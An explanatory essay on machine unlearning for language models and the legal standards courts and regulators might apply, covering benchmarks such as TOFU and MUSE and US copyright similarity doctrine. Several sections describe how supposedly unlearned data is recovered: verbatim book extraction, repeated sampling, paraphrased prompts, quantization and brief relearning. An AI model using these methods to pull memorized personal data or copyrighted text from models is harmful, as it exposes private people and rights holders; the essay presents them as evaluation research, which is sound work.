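# What legal standard of removal could machine unlearning evaluations be held to?

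## What does it mean to remove something from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that chosen training data no longer affects it, without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete data about them. Companies could delete data from a search index or a mail account, but removing it from a neural network turned out to be much harder. Since then, authors and news publishers have sued AI developers over copyright, and regulators have required some companies to delete models. In all these settings, someone may have to decide whether a developer has removed something, but neither courts nor regulators have settled what would count as sufficient removal.

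Suppose a developer trains a language model on text collected from the web, including a novel that is still in copyright and a page giving a private person's home address. The novelist wants the novel removed from the model, and the private person wants the address removed.

### From text to weights

A language model is a neural network: a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how the weights get their values. They start out random, and the network's output is meaningless. A training program then feeds in examples, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form, one step is

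new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

where the gradient records how much the error would rise if each weight rose a little. For text, the program first cuts each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the error measures how badly the network predicted the next one. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, give the example of "once upon a": after training on fairy tales, a model should rate "time" as the likeliest next token. Image generators have a different training process, but they too end up as a large set of weights fitted to pictures and captions.

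Training on the novel makes a long series of small changes to weights that every other document also changes. Once training is over, the model runs without the files. If the developer then deletes the novel and the address page from the dataset, the weights stay exactly the same. The deletion affects only models later trained on that dataset.

The developer also can't simply look up the novel's weights and set them to zero. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tried something similar. They trained small models on 20,000 simple stories plus 100 stories that they repeated 128 times, so that the models would memorize them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched them off. One of their two search methods worked very well on the random strings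 but much less well on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's general command of language more than removing the random strings did. They argue that a network can store a well-formed sentence by reusing the parts it uses for English in general, and they prove for a simplified network that training favors this kind of overlap. A novel is ordinary prose, so it should be hard to isolate. A street address is more arbitrary and may be easier to isolate, though they did not test one.

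*Guess or Recall?* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from experiments by Huang, Yang and Potts, that a memorized paragraph has no single location in the model because many different triggers in the preceding text help to bring it out. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) present contrary evidence in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They worked with Pythia, a family of small open models whose makers published the training data and many intermediate versions, and traced which parameters had most reduced the error on memorized passages. By intervening on a small set of these parameters, mostly in the lower layers, they could knock out memorization in the final model. Memorized text is therefore not always spread evenly across the network. But they studied samples of only 32 sequences per category, in models of at most 6.9 billion parameters,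 and they had records of the training process that a novelist suing a developer would not initially have.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

What a model learns from a novel is mostly grammar, vocabulary, and how dialogue tends to go. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorized a piece of training data only when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that particular piece. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. If the user deliberately sought the copy, the output is also extraction. Memorization is thus a property of the weights, fixed during training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when someone uses the model.

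An image example shows where the line runs. Researchers prompted the image generator Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a slightly grainy version of one photograph from its training set. That is extraction. A picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in an English town is not, even though anyone would recognize the character, because no such picture existed to be memorized. (Copyright law may still take an interest in Darth Vader, which is one reason why the technical and the legal questions come apart.)

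A match between a model's output and a text is evidence of memorization only if it is too long to be likely by chance. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the convention in the field at 50 tokens or more, about 37 words. Cooper and colleagues far exceeded that length when they extracted the whole of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper criticizes a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which counted matching runs of only five words and reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Five words in a row can match by chance, or because the prompt supplied them. In 24 of the paper's 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

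The convention suits the novel better than the address. An address is perhaps ten words long, too short to reach 37, so an examiner needs some other reason to rule out that the model guessed it. For both items, a failed attempt at extraction proves little, because a model can memorize text even if nobody has yet found a prompt that extracts it.

### The model that never saw the data

Researchers usually define successful removal by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out the standard version of this definition. It divides the training set *D* into the forget set *F*, which is the data whose effect should be removed (here the novel or the address page), and the retain set *R*, which is the rest. Training a model from scratch on *R* with the same procedure produces the retrained reference model.

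Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different weights. The definition therefore compares probability distributions and not individual models. Write Θ′ for the model after unlearning and Θ*ᵣ* for the retrained reference. Exact unlearning requires the two to have the same distribution. Approximate unlearning requires only that the distance between the distributions, on some stated measure, stays below a tolerance τ. One popular measure comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any one record. It demands, for every set *S* of possible models,

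Pr[Θ′ ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ*ᵣ* ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. The formula leaves open how small ε has to be. Liu asks who is supposed to decide that, and for a court the answer cannot come from the mathematics.

Exact unlearning does not always need a full retrain. In a scheme called SISA, which Liu describes, the developer splits the training set into *N* separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. To remove the novel, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, using roughly 1/*N* of the compute of a full retrain. Anyone who can check that the developer followed this procedure knows that the novel had no effect on the other models. However, the developer must have split the training this way from the start,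 which developers of today's large language models generally have not done.

### Different goals under one name

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several things that people mean by removal. A developer can take data out of the training set, take the data's influence out of the model, or keep certain content out of the outputs. Achieving one of these does not achieve the others, and a legal demand may require any of them.

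To suppress outputs, the developer can add a filter that blocks long passages of the novel, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to refuse requests for the address. Most methods called "unlearning" for generative AI work on outputs like this, because retraining costs too much. But the weights may still encode the text, and if the developer has published them, anyone can run the model without the filter. The operator may also have to keep a copy of the address in order to block it.

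Even if the developer retrains without the novel, the new model may produce text close to the original, because reviews, fan sites and pirated copies elsewhere in the training set may still contain long passages from it. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently because those pictures included people's holiday photographs. The same can happen with personal data. A model may produce a particular phone number by generalizing from other numbers, or infer someone's health status from data about similar people and details that the user types in. The developer could enlarge the forget set to try to prevent this, but removing everything that touches on the novel would also remove much that nobody objected to. And no change to a model controls what people do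 with its outputs.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full legal compliance. They suggest that judges and policymakers ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, rather than expect perfect results. Several of these scholars and engineers worked at Google or Microsoft when they wrote the proposal, and those companies would gain from a forgiving standard. Their technical argument does not depend on the proposal, and one could accept every mismatch they list but conclude that the law should demand retraining, or that developers should not have used the data at all.

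Yoon and colleagues think the vocabulary does harm, and that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified forget set, judged against retraining without it. They sort much of the other work that goes by the name into lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling the model's internal representations, overwriting facts, training refusals, and filtering at the time of use. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to math problems and must later unlearn them. A model that refuses to answer those problems may pass a simple test, but if it is still better at mathematics because of the solutions, their influence remains. They argue that many benchmark scores would not reveal this influence.

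They consider the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison, and reply that developers should then name the best available substitute or claim less. They largely grant a second objection, that for many purposes it is enough if the system does not answer, and ask only that people call this something else. That concession matters a great deal for legal purposes. A person whose address is in the training set may care only that no stranger can get it out, in which case a reliable filter gives her what she wants and retraining may not. If she objects to the company having used her data in the first place, retraining without it gives her what she wants and a filter may not.

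### Three legal demands

In a copyright claim, an author, publisher or other rights holder sues the developer. In the running case, the rights holder is the novelist. *The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that their models had memorized its articles. The claimant may object to the copying of works for training, to outputs that resemble those works, or to the model itself if its weights count as a copy. Whether they do is a separate dispute. Claimants usually ask for money and an order to stop, and US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies.

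Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can ask the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, to erase personal data about them, subject to exceptions. They need not show that anyone copied creative work. Contact details are personal data, as the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, confirms in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Whether the right extends beyond the dataset to the trained weights depends on whether the weights contain personal data, which is contested. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary from Privacy World, reports that the draft concedes developers cannot yet easily make a model unlearn what it has learned.

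A court or a regulator, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, may order a company to destroy material after a violation or as part of a settlement. The order may cover only the unlawfully obtained data, or also the models and algorithms the company built with it, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Whether the company has complied depends on what the order says. Unlearning is unlikely to satisfy an order to delete a model, while an order to delete data "and anything derived from it" raises all the difficulties above.

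### Who has to prove it, and how well

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence has to be. In a copyright suit the novelist has to prove copying, but in the United States a developer who relies on fair use, the defense that permits some unlicensed copying, has to prove that it applies. American and British civil courts mostly ask whether a fact is more likely than not. German judges must be personally convinced to the point of having no reasonable doubt, though they need not exclude every other possibility. Someone who accuses a company of defying an American court order usually needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. Under the GDPR much of the burden shifts to the developer, because Article 5(2) requires a controller to be able to demonstrate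 compliance with the data protection principles. Under the EDPB's draft, this duty applies even where a developer cannot easily tell whose data a scraped collection contains.

Whether the developer wins on a given test result can therefore depend on who has to prove what. Suppose an expert sends the model 1,000 prompts drawn at random from some realistic collection, and the address never appears. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the expert can be 95% confident that the true rate for prompts of that kind is below about 3 in 1,000. If the person must prove that the model gives out her address, this test gives her no evidence. If the developer must prove that it never will, the test is not enough, because it can't rule out a small rate above zero and covers no other kind of prompt. Inspecting the weights may not help the developer either. Liu describes research on "forging", which shows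 that two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so the weights alone may not reveal whether the address page was in the training data.

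## What do unlearning benchmarks measure, and what do they miss?

If the weights may not reveal whether the address page was in the training data, an examiner has to judge by the model's behavior, and ideally compare it with the behavior of the retrained reference model. Nobody has such a reference for a large commercial model, so researchers work on a small scale instead. They fine-tune an existing model on news articles, books or invented question-and-answer pairs, and set aside part of that material as the forget set. Fine-tuning a second copy of the original model without the forget set takes little compute, and this copy serves as the reference. A benchmark is a published set of such material with scoring rules, so that different teams can try their methods on the same task.

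*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge from the weights or only to suppress it in the output. The simplest method intended for removal, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the forget set to raise the model's error on those texts, but it easily ruins the rest of the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which most of the experiments below use, also raises that error, but far more gently. *SoK* discusses evidence that many methods intended to remove knowledge also end up only suppressing it. A good benchmark would let a court determine whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed.

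### Two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

Checking whether the model still gives the right answer would not be enough, since it might refuse, or reword the answer. The main TOFU score therefore uses the probabilities that the model assigns to answers it may never give. For each question *q*, GPT-4 also wrote a paraphrase *ã* of the right answer and five wrong answers *â* in the same sentence pattern. If the question is what genre an invented author writes in, the paraphrase might name historical fiction and a wrong answer romance. The truth ratio is

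*R* = (average over the wrong answers of P(*â* | *q*)^(1/|*â*|)) ÷ P(*ã* | *q*)^(1/|*ã*|),

where |*a*| is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not look unlikely merely because they are long. Suppose a model gives the paraphrased right answer 0.5 per token and the wrong ones 0.1 on average. Then *R* is 0.2, and the model clearly favors the truth. A model that knows nothing about the author might give 0.2 and 0.18, for a ratio of 0.9.

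A single ratio means little, because an ignorant model can guess well. Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference, and compare the two collections using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For each value *x*, the test takes the share of each model's ratios that lie at or below *x*. Its statistic *D* is the largest difference between the two shares:

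*D* = max over *x* of |*Fᵤ*(*x*) − *Fᵣ*(*x*)|.

From *D* and the number of questions *n* comes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. That p-value is the "forget quality", and Maini and colleagues read a high one as strong forgetting, with the usual 0.05 as the line. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a handy approximation:

p ≈ 2 × e^(−*n* × *D*²).

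A forget set of two authors has 40 questions. If 24 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are at or below 0.8, compared with 14 of the reference's, and this is the widest gap between their cumulative distributions, then *D* = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. This gives p ≈ 2 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.16, so the model passes. With 20 authors and the same proportions, the counts are 240 and 140 out of 400. The model is exactly as far from the reference as before, with *D* still 0.25, but it fails badly because p ≈ 2 × e^(−25), or about 3 in 100 billion.

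A high p-value therefore means only that the test found no difference, and a test with few questions detects only large differences. In the TOFU study, Maini and colleagues compared the reference with a Llama-2-7B model that had trained on everything and unlearned nothing. On 400 questions the p-value was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which by the formula above corresponds to a *D* of roughly 0.33. If the gap had been the same but the test had used only 20 questions about one author, p would have been about 0.2, and a model that had forgotten nothing would have passed. The private person with the address page could face this problem, because there may be only a handful of questions to ask about her. If the developer has to prove removal, it would be fairer to fix the largest tolerable gap in advance and require enough questions to show that the true gap is smaller.

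A model that produces gibberish can also pass, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and its truth ratios can then resemble those of the reference. To catch this, Maini and colleagues paired forget quality with a second score, model utility. This is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so it drops close to zero if any one measurement does. None of their four methods crossed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the two-author forget set. Some did on the larger sets, but those models had become unusable.

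Forget quality also depends on which wording of the answers is scored. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to the two-author set in Llama-3.1-8B. When they scored the model on paraphrased answers, forget quality, reported as a power of ten, rose from −20.73 to −5.03. That is still a clear fail, since 0.05 corresponds to about −1.3, but it would look like great progress on a chart of competing methods. Yet in the examples they print, the model still repeated the original answers word for word, and its score was far worse when they used the original wording.

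### MUSE and its six criteria

An author who wants a novel removed from a model cares about more than whether the model can answer a set of factual questions. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bases its criteria on what data owners and model developers would want. The owner wants the model to stop reproducing the text, stop answering questions about its content, and give no sign that the text was ever in the training set. The developer wants the model to stay useful and the method to handle large forget sets and successive requests. *MUSE* tests eight methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books.

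For the first two criteria they use ROUGE-L, a score that researchers originally devised for grading automatic summaries. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the true text gives recall, which TOFU also reports. MUSE uses a version that takes the length of the model's output into account as well. To test for verbatim memorization, Lee and colleagues feed the model the opening of each passage and compare its continuation with the real one:

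verbatim score = average over the forget set of ROUGE-L(model's continuation, true continuation).

For knowledge, they ask questions about the passages and score the answers in the same way.

ROUGE-L counts matching words and gives every word equal weight. Suppose the true answer is "The author mainly writes books in the genre of historical fiction", which has eleven words. A model that answers "The author mainly writes books in the genre of romance" matches nine of them in order, so its recall is 0.82 even though it gets the only important fact wrong. The correct answer "Historical fiction" scores only 0.18. For this reason, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, avoid ROUGE-L on TOFU and use a second model to judge whether an answer implies the true one.

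The third criterion relies on membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on texts they have trained on, so an unusually small error suggests membership. Lee and colleagues run such a test on the forget set and on similar articles that the model never saw, and summarize how well it separates the two groups in a number called the AUC. At 0.5 the test does no better than a coin toss. As they set it up, a value near 0 means that the forget set looks strikingly familiar to the model, and a value near 1 that it looks strikingly strange. They then compare with the reference:

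privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference.

These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B on the news articles. All are on a scale of 100, and the last column shows how well the model answers questions about the retain set.

| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | Privacy leakage | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
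| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent gets a nearly perfect score for the data owner by destroying the model. The model in the last row almost never continues an article correctly, so a publisher who tested only for copied text would be satisfied. But it still answers questions about the articles far better than the reference does. Its privacy leakage is also above 100, because it now assigns the articles such low probability that an examiner could tell someone had tried to remove them. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. Usefulness also fell as they enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and as they processed four removal requests in a row, which is a problem for a company that expects a steady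 stream of requests.

Researchers do not agree on what a good membership score looks like. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods on image classifiers, scoring each by the share of the forget set that a membership test labels as never seen and counting higher as better. By the reasoning in MUSE, a share well above that of the reference would reveal that the forget set had been used in training. Li and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, and that even competition-winning methods did well in some scenarios and badly in others.

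### Testing the tests

TOFU and MUSE both date from 2024, and later work has extended them more than replaced them. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025), which shares several authors with TOFU, combines the two with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, in one software package with nine methods and 16 metrics. The code pages of TOFU and MUSE now direct users to it. Papers from 2026 still report TOFU scores, but some calculate or interpret the truth ratio differently, so an expert witness who cites one would have to specify which version. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, where TOFU takes the arithmetic mean. *KUDA* (2026) treats a ratio near 1 as success, whereas TOFU defines success as matching the reference model's ratios, whatever they are.

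Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves, which earlier benchmarks had not done. They trained 30 small models (Llama-3.2-1B) on material that contained the facts in TOFU's 20-author forget set, in various formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A faithful metric should score the first group higher. They used AUC to measure how well each metric separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

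They then took roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that scored as unlearned on that metric and had lost no more than 20% of their usefulness. These are the models a developer would present as successes, and they were put through two further tests.

The first of these tests was relearning. They trained each model a little further on the forget set and watched the score come back. Any model will learn a text that someone shows it, so the return alone proves nothing. What counts is whether it comes back faster than in a model that never saw the text. Their relearning figure is

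*r* = (reference's gain in score) ÷ (unlearned model's gain in score), capped at 1.

The other test was quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer digits, in this case 4 bits. Many people who run models on their own computers do this routinely, and it adds no information. The figure is the score before quantization divided by the score after, again capped at 1.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
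|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength, which did best overall, measures how much of a text the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly. Membership inference was very good at telling the two groups of 30 apart, but after quantization the scores of supposedly unlearned models roughly doubled. Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues in which quantization turned a good result on MUSE's privacy score into a bad one. This is probably because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, so rounding moves many of them back. A developer that has published the weights can't stop anyone from quantizing them.

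The truth ratio's relearning score of 0.43 means that, on this capped average, the reference model regained less than half as much as models that had passed. Those models evidently still held something of the forget set. A stranger might still have been unable to extract the text before the extra training, and that may be what matters to the person with the address. A company ordered to destroy everything derived from certain data would find this head start much harder to explain away.

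They also found that the order of methods changes greatly when the same kinds of measurement are combined in other ways. A method called SimNPO came first in their main ranking. Plain NPO preserved almost all of the model's usefulness and scored well on forgetting, but it ranked near the bottom because its privacy score was 0.06 out of 1.

### Asking again, and asking differently

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. Most benchmarks instead take the most likely token every time. This makes results reproducible, but it hides any answer that was only slightly less likely than the one the model gave.

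Reisizadeh and colleagues put the randomness back and let the model answer each question many times. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers. If an answer either leaks the fact or does not, and leaks it with probability *s*, then

leak@k = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers. One study sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question from versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with no restriction on the sampling. Before unlearning, leakage was 0.29 for a single answer and 0.89 for the answer that leaked most out of 128. After unlearning with NPO, the figures were 0.21 and 0.75. Leakage also rose with the number of answers for other standard methods. When the study restricted sampling to the few most likely tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the number of answers grew. A company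 can impose such settings when it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it has released the weights.

Rewording the question can have a similar effect. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) attack several unlearning methods to show that the fault lies with properties many benchmarks share rather than with any one method. They also grant that a comprehensive benchmark would be extremely difficult to build. Any fixed list of questions has this weakness, especially if the developer knows the list and can tune the model to it. In a dispute, it would be safer for the other side or a neutral expert to write the questions after the developer has finished unlearning.

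### What the model learned from the book

The novelist may also object if the model retains material derived from the book, beyond its sentences and facts. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test whether forgetting a book extends to such material. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel published after the model's original training. They applied a membership score to that novel's fan fiction, and sentences looked less forgotten the further they lay from the novel's own sentences in the model's internal representation. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they describe the setup, the model had also trained on the fan fiction, so a reference model retrained on everything except the novel would have known it too.

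Their main experiment avoids that problem. They generated new sentences that a model rates as more probable after training on the forget set, but that lie far from the forget set in the same internal representation. They did this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three forget sets: the novel, a collection of toxic comments, and texts on biological weapons. They applied two unlearning methods to each combination and scored the resulting 18 models on seven metrics. In 61.1% of cases, the average score for the derived sentences differed from that for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation, and mostly the derived sentences looked less forgotten. Jia and colleagues chose these sentences to expose failures in the metrics, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary derived writing survives unlearning. The result does show that a good score on the forget set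 doesn't establish that the model has forgotten everything it learned from that set.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) examine style more directly in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literature and had another language model grade how closely the output followed the originals in writing style, narrative voice, characters and plot. Fine-tuning raised the similarity on all of these. Unlearning with NPO then lowered it substantially but left detectable traces of style. But the models had shown some similarity even before they trained on those works, so some of the remaining similarity may not come from that training. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how such grades relate to infringement.

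### How much should a model that never saw the data know?

Defenders of a model can reply that some leakage is unavoidable, or harmless, because a model can learn the same facts elsewhere. The benchmarks give this reply considerable support. In MUSE, the reference model scored 33.1 on questions about news articles it had never seen. It scored 28.9 on the Harry Potter books, where some knowledge is expected because the retain set is a fan wiki about the same stories. Even in TOFU, where the retain set contains no facts about the forgotten authors, the reference model's leakage score was 0.17 for a single answer and 0.62 for the highest-scoring of 128. Presumably it guessed from names, birthplaces and the wording of the questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues quote a MUSE question about which bus route was to replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The reference model had not seen the article,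 but it gave the correct answer, 669, within 64 tries.

Leakage should therefore be compared with the reference, not with zero, but NPO does not do well on that comparison either. On a single answer, the model before unlearning leaked 0.119 more than the reference, and NPO removed about 69% of that excess. On the best of 128 answers, it removed only 53% of the excess. The reply explains why the reference leaks at all, but not the excess that remains after NPO.

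It also creates a difficulty for methods that aim for zero leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues built a method that samples the model's answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. It reduced leakage on the best of 128 answers to 0.04, compared with 0.62 for the reference. That is an excellent result if the goal is to stop the facts from leaking, but a large deviation if unlearning means matching a model that never saw the data. An examiner could use that deviation to work out what the developer had removed.

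Cho and colleagues measure deviations of this sort in both directions. They let the unlearned model and the reference each write 100 answers to a question, and check how probable each model finds the other's answers:

FADE = average over the reference's answers of log(*pᵣ* ÷ *pᵤ*) + average over the unlearned model's answers of log(*pᵤ* ÷ *pᵣ*),

where *pᵣ* and *pᵤ* are the probabilities that the reference and the unlearned model assign to an answer. Two identical models would score zero. Cho and colleagues also compared references trained with different random seeds, to see how close to zero one can realistically get. None of the five unlearning methods they tried on TOFU came near that level, including one with almost perfect forget quality on the 20-author set. With gradient ascent, the model moved further from the reference as unlearning went on.

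One question asks what an invented author's father did for a living. Three reference models that had never seen the answer made sensible guesses, giving "a professional videographer" probabilities between about 0.2% and 30%. After NPO, the model gave the same answer a probability of roughly one in 80 billion and tended to write gibberish instead. Unlearning had suppressed the plausible guesses that a model never trained on the author would make. Image generators showed a similar pattern. After one method was used to remove Monet's style from Stable Diffusion, it scored perfectly on a classifier test, with no Monet detected in any of the pictures. But the model's FADE relative to a reference model had risen from 84.4 before unlearning to 180.9, compared with 0.27 between two reference models.

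All these comparisons need a reference, which researchers have because they fine-tune a fairly small model on the forget set. Maini and colleagues describe this as a limitation they accepted deliberately. A novel that entered a commercial model during its original training, perhaps in many copies, is a harder case. The developer could attribute a leak to reviews and fan sites, and no one could check. Comparison with a reference also helps less with the address than with the novel. If another page in the retain set contains the address, the reference may reveal it, and an unlearned model that matches the reference perfectly would then reveal it too.

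## When is an output similar enough to infringe copyright?

Suppose a developer has tried to unlearn the novel, and the novelist then gets the model to write a chapter that strongly reminds her of her book. A researcher would compare the model with a reference model that was never trained on the book. A court hearing her copyright claim would mainly compare the chapter with the novel, disregarding similarities in things that nobody can own, such as facts and ideas.

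### What a US plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, the novelist must prove that she owns a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied her work, and that the copy is substantially similar to the parts of it that copyright protects. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) applied these requirements to material used for training an AI system. Ownership should be the easiest of these to prove. If she registered her copyright before publication or within five years after it, the court presumes that the copyright is valid unless the developer shows otherwise.

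The classic account of the other two requirements comes from *Arnstein v. Porter*, a 1946 case in which the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of stealing his melodies. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, distinguished between copying and copying too much. Arnstein could prove copying with an admission or with circumstantial evidence, usually evidence that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar. Experts could analyze both songs to help the jury. Without evidence of access, the similarities had to be so striking that coincidence could not credibly explain them. But whether Porter had taken too much depended on what ordinary listeners would hear, and expert analysis did not count on that question. The judges sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter.

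With a language model, the training set settles most of the dispute about access. Someone who independently writes the same words does not infringe, so the developer can defend itself by showing that the similar passage did not come from the novel. A retrained reference model would be good evidence for this. If it writes the same passage about as often as the unlearned model does, the passage probably comes from another source. However, the reference model may have trained on other copies of the novel, and copying from a copy is still copying the original.

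### Setting aside what nobody owns

Copyright protects an author's expression, but not the underlying ideas or facts. It also doesn't protect stock elements that follow from the type of work, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*. Bibas gives the example of the damsel in distress in a historical romance. If an idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways, the expression "merges" with the idea and isn't protected either.

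In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit turned these exclusions into a procedure for comparing computer programs. It has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the plaintiff's program at several levels of generality, from its overall purpose down to individual lines of code.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, it removes whatever copyright does not protect: ideas, parts that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and material in the public domain.
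3. **Comparison.** It compares what remains with the defendant's program, and considers how important any copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

For a novel, the most general level might be "a woman investigates her brother's death," which anyone may use. At some more detailed level, the particular events, their sequence and the characters become the author's own expression. No formula fixes that level, and Judge Learned Hand, who introduced the idea of such levels in a 1930 case about a stage play and a film, thought nobody could ever draw the line precisely.

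The facts of *Altai* are unusually similar to unlearning. A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai took source code with him and used it for about 30% of an Altai product. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers, who had never seen the stolen code, rewrite those parts. Altai had to pay damages for the old version, but the court found that the new one did not infringe. The few remaining similarities were in elements that the filtration step removed. The rewrite corresponds to retraining without the forget set. Altai could show who wrote the new code and what they had seen, but the developer of an approximately unlearned model has no equivalent evidence, because the new weights start from weights that were trained on the forget set.

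The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires a plaintiff to pass two tests. Under the extrinsic test, the court sets aside unprotected features and compares the rest, often with the help of experts. For stories, the features compared are plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events, so an expert could use a measurement of plot similarity. A judge can end the case if the plaintiff fails this test, but leaves the intrinsic test to the jury, which decides from its own impression whether an ordinary reader would find the two works substantially similar in their total concept and feel.

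How similar a copy must be to infringe also depends on the original. A work with little protected expression, such as a list of legal rules, has a "thin" copyright, and the Ninth Circuit requires a copy to be nearly identical to infringe it. Bibas did not adopt that exact test, but he applied the principle that the less protected expression a work contains, the closer the copy must be. A fixed similarity threshold for all works would therefore be wrong in US law, even if researchers could measure similarity perfectly.

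### A few hundred words can be enough

In 1979 *The Nation* magazine obtained the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford and printed an article that quoted about 300 words from the manuscript of about 200,000, or 0.15%. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected the magazine's fair use defense. Some of the quotations came from Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, and the justices accepted that the magazine had taken the heart of the book. It also mattered that the book was unpublished and that *The Nation* wanted to print the material first, so the case does not make every 300-word quotation unlawful. But it does mean that copying a tiny share of a work is not a defense by itself.

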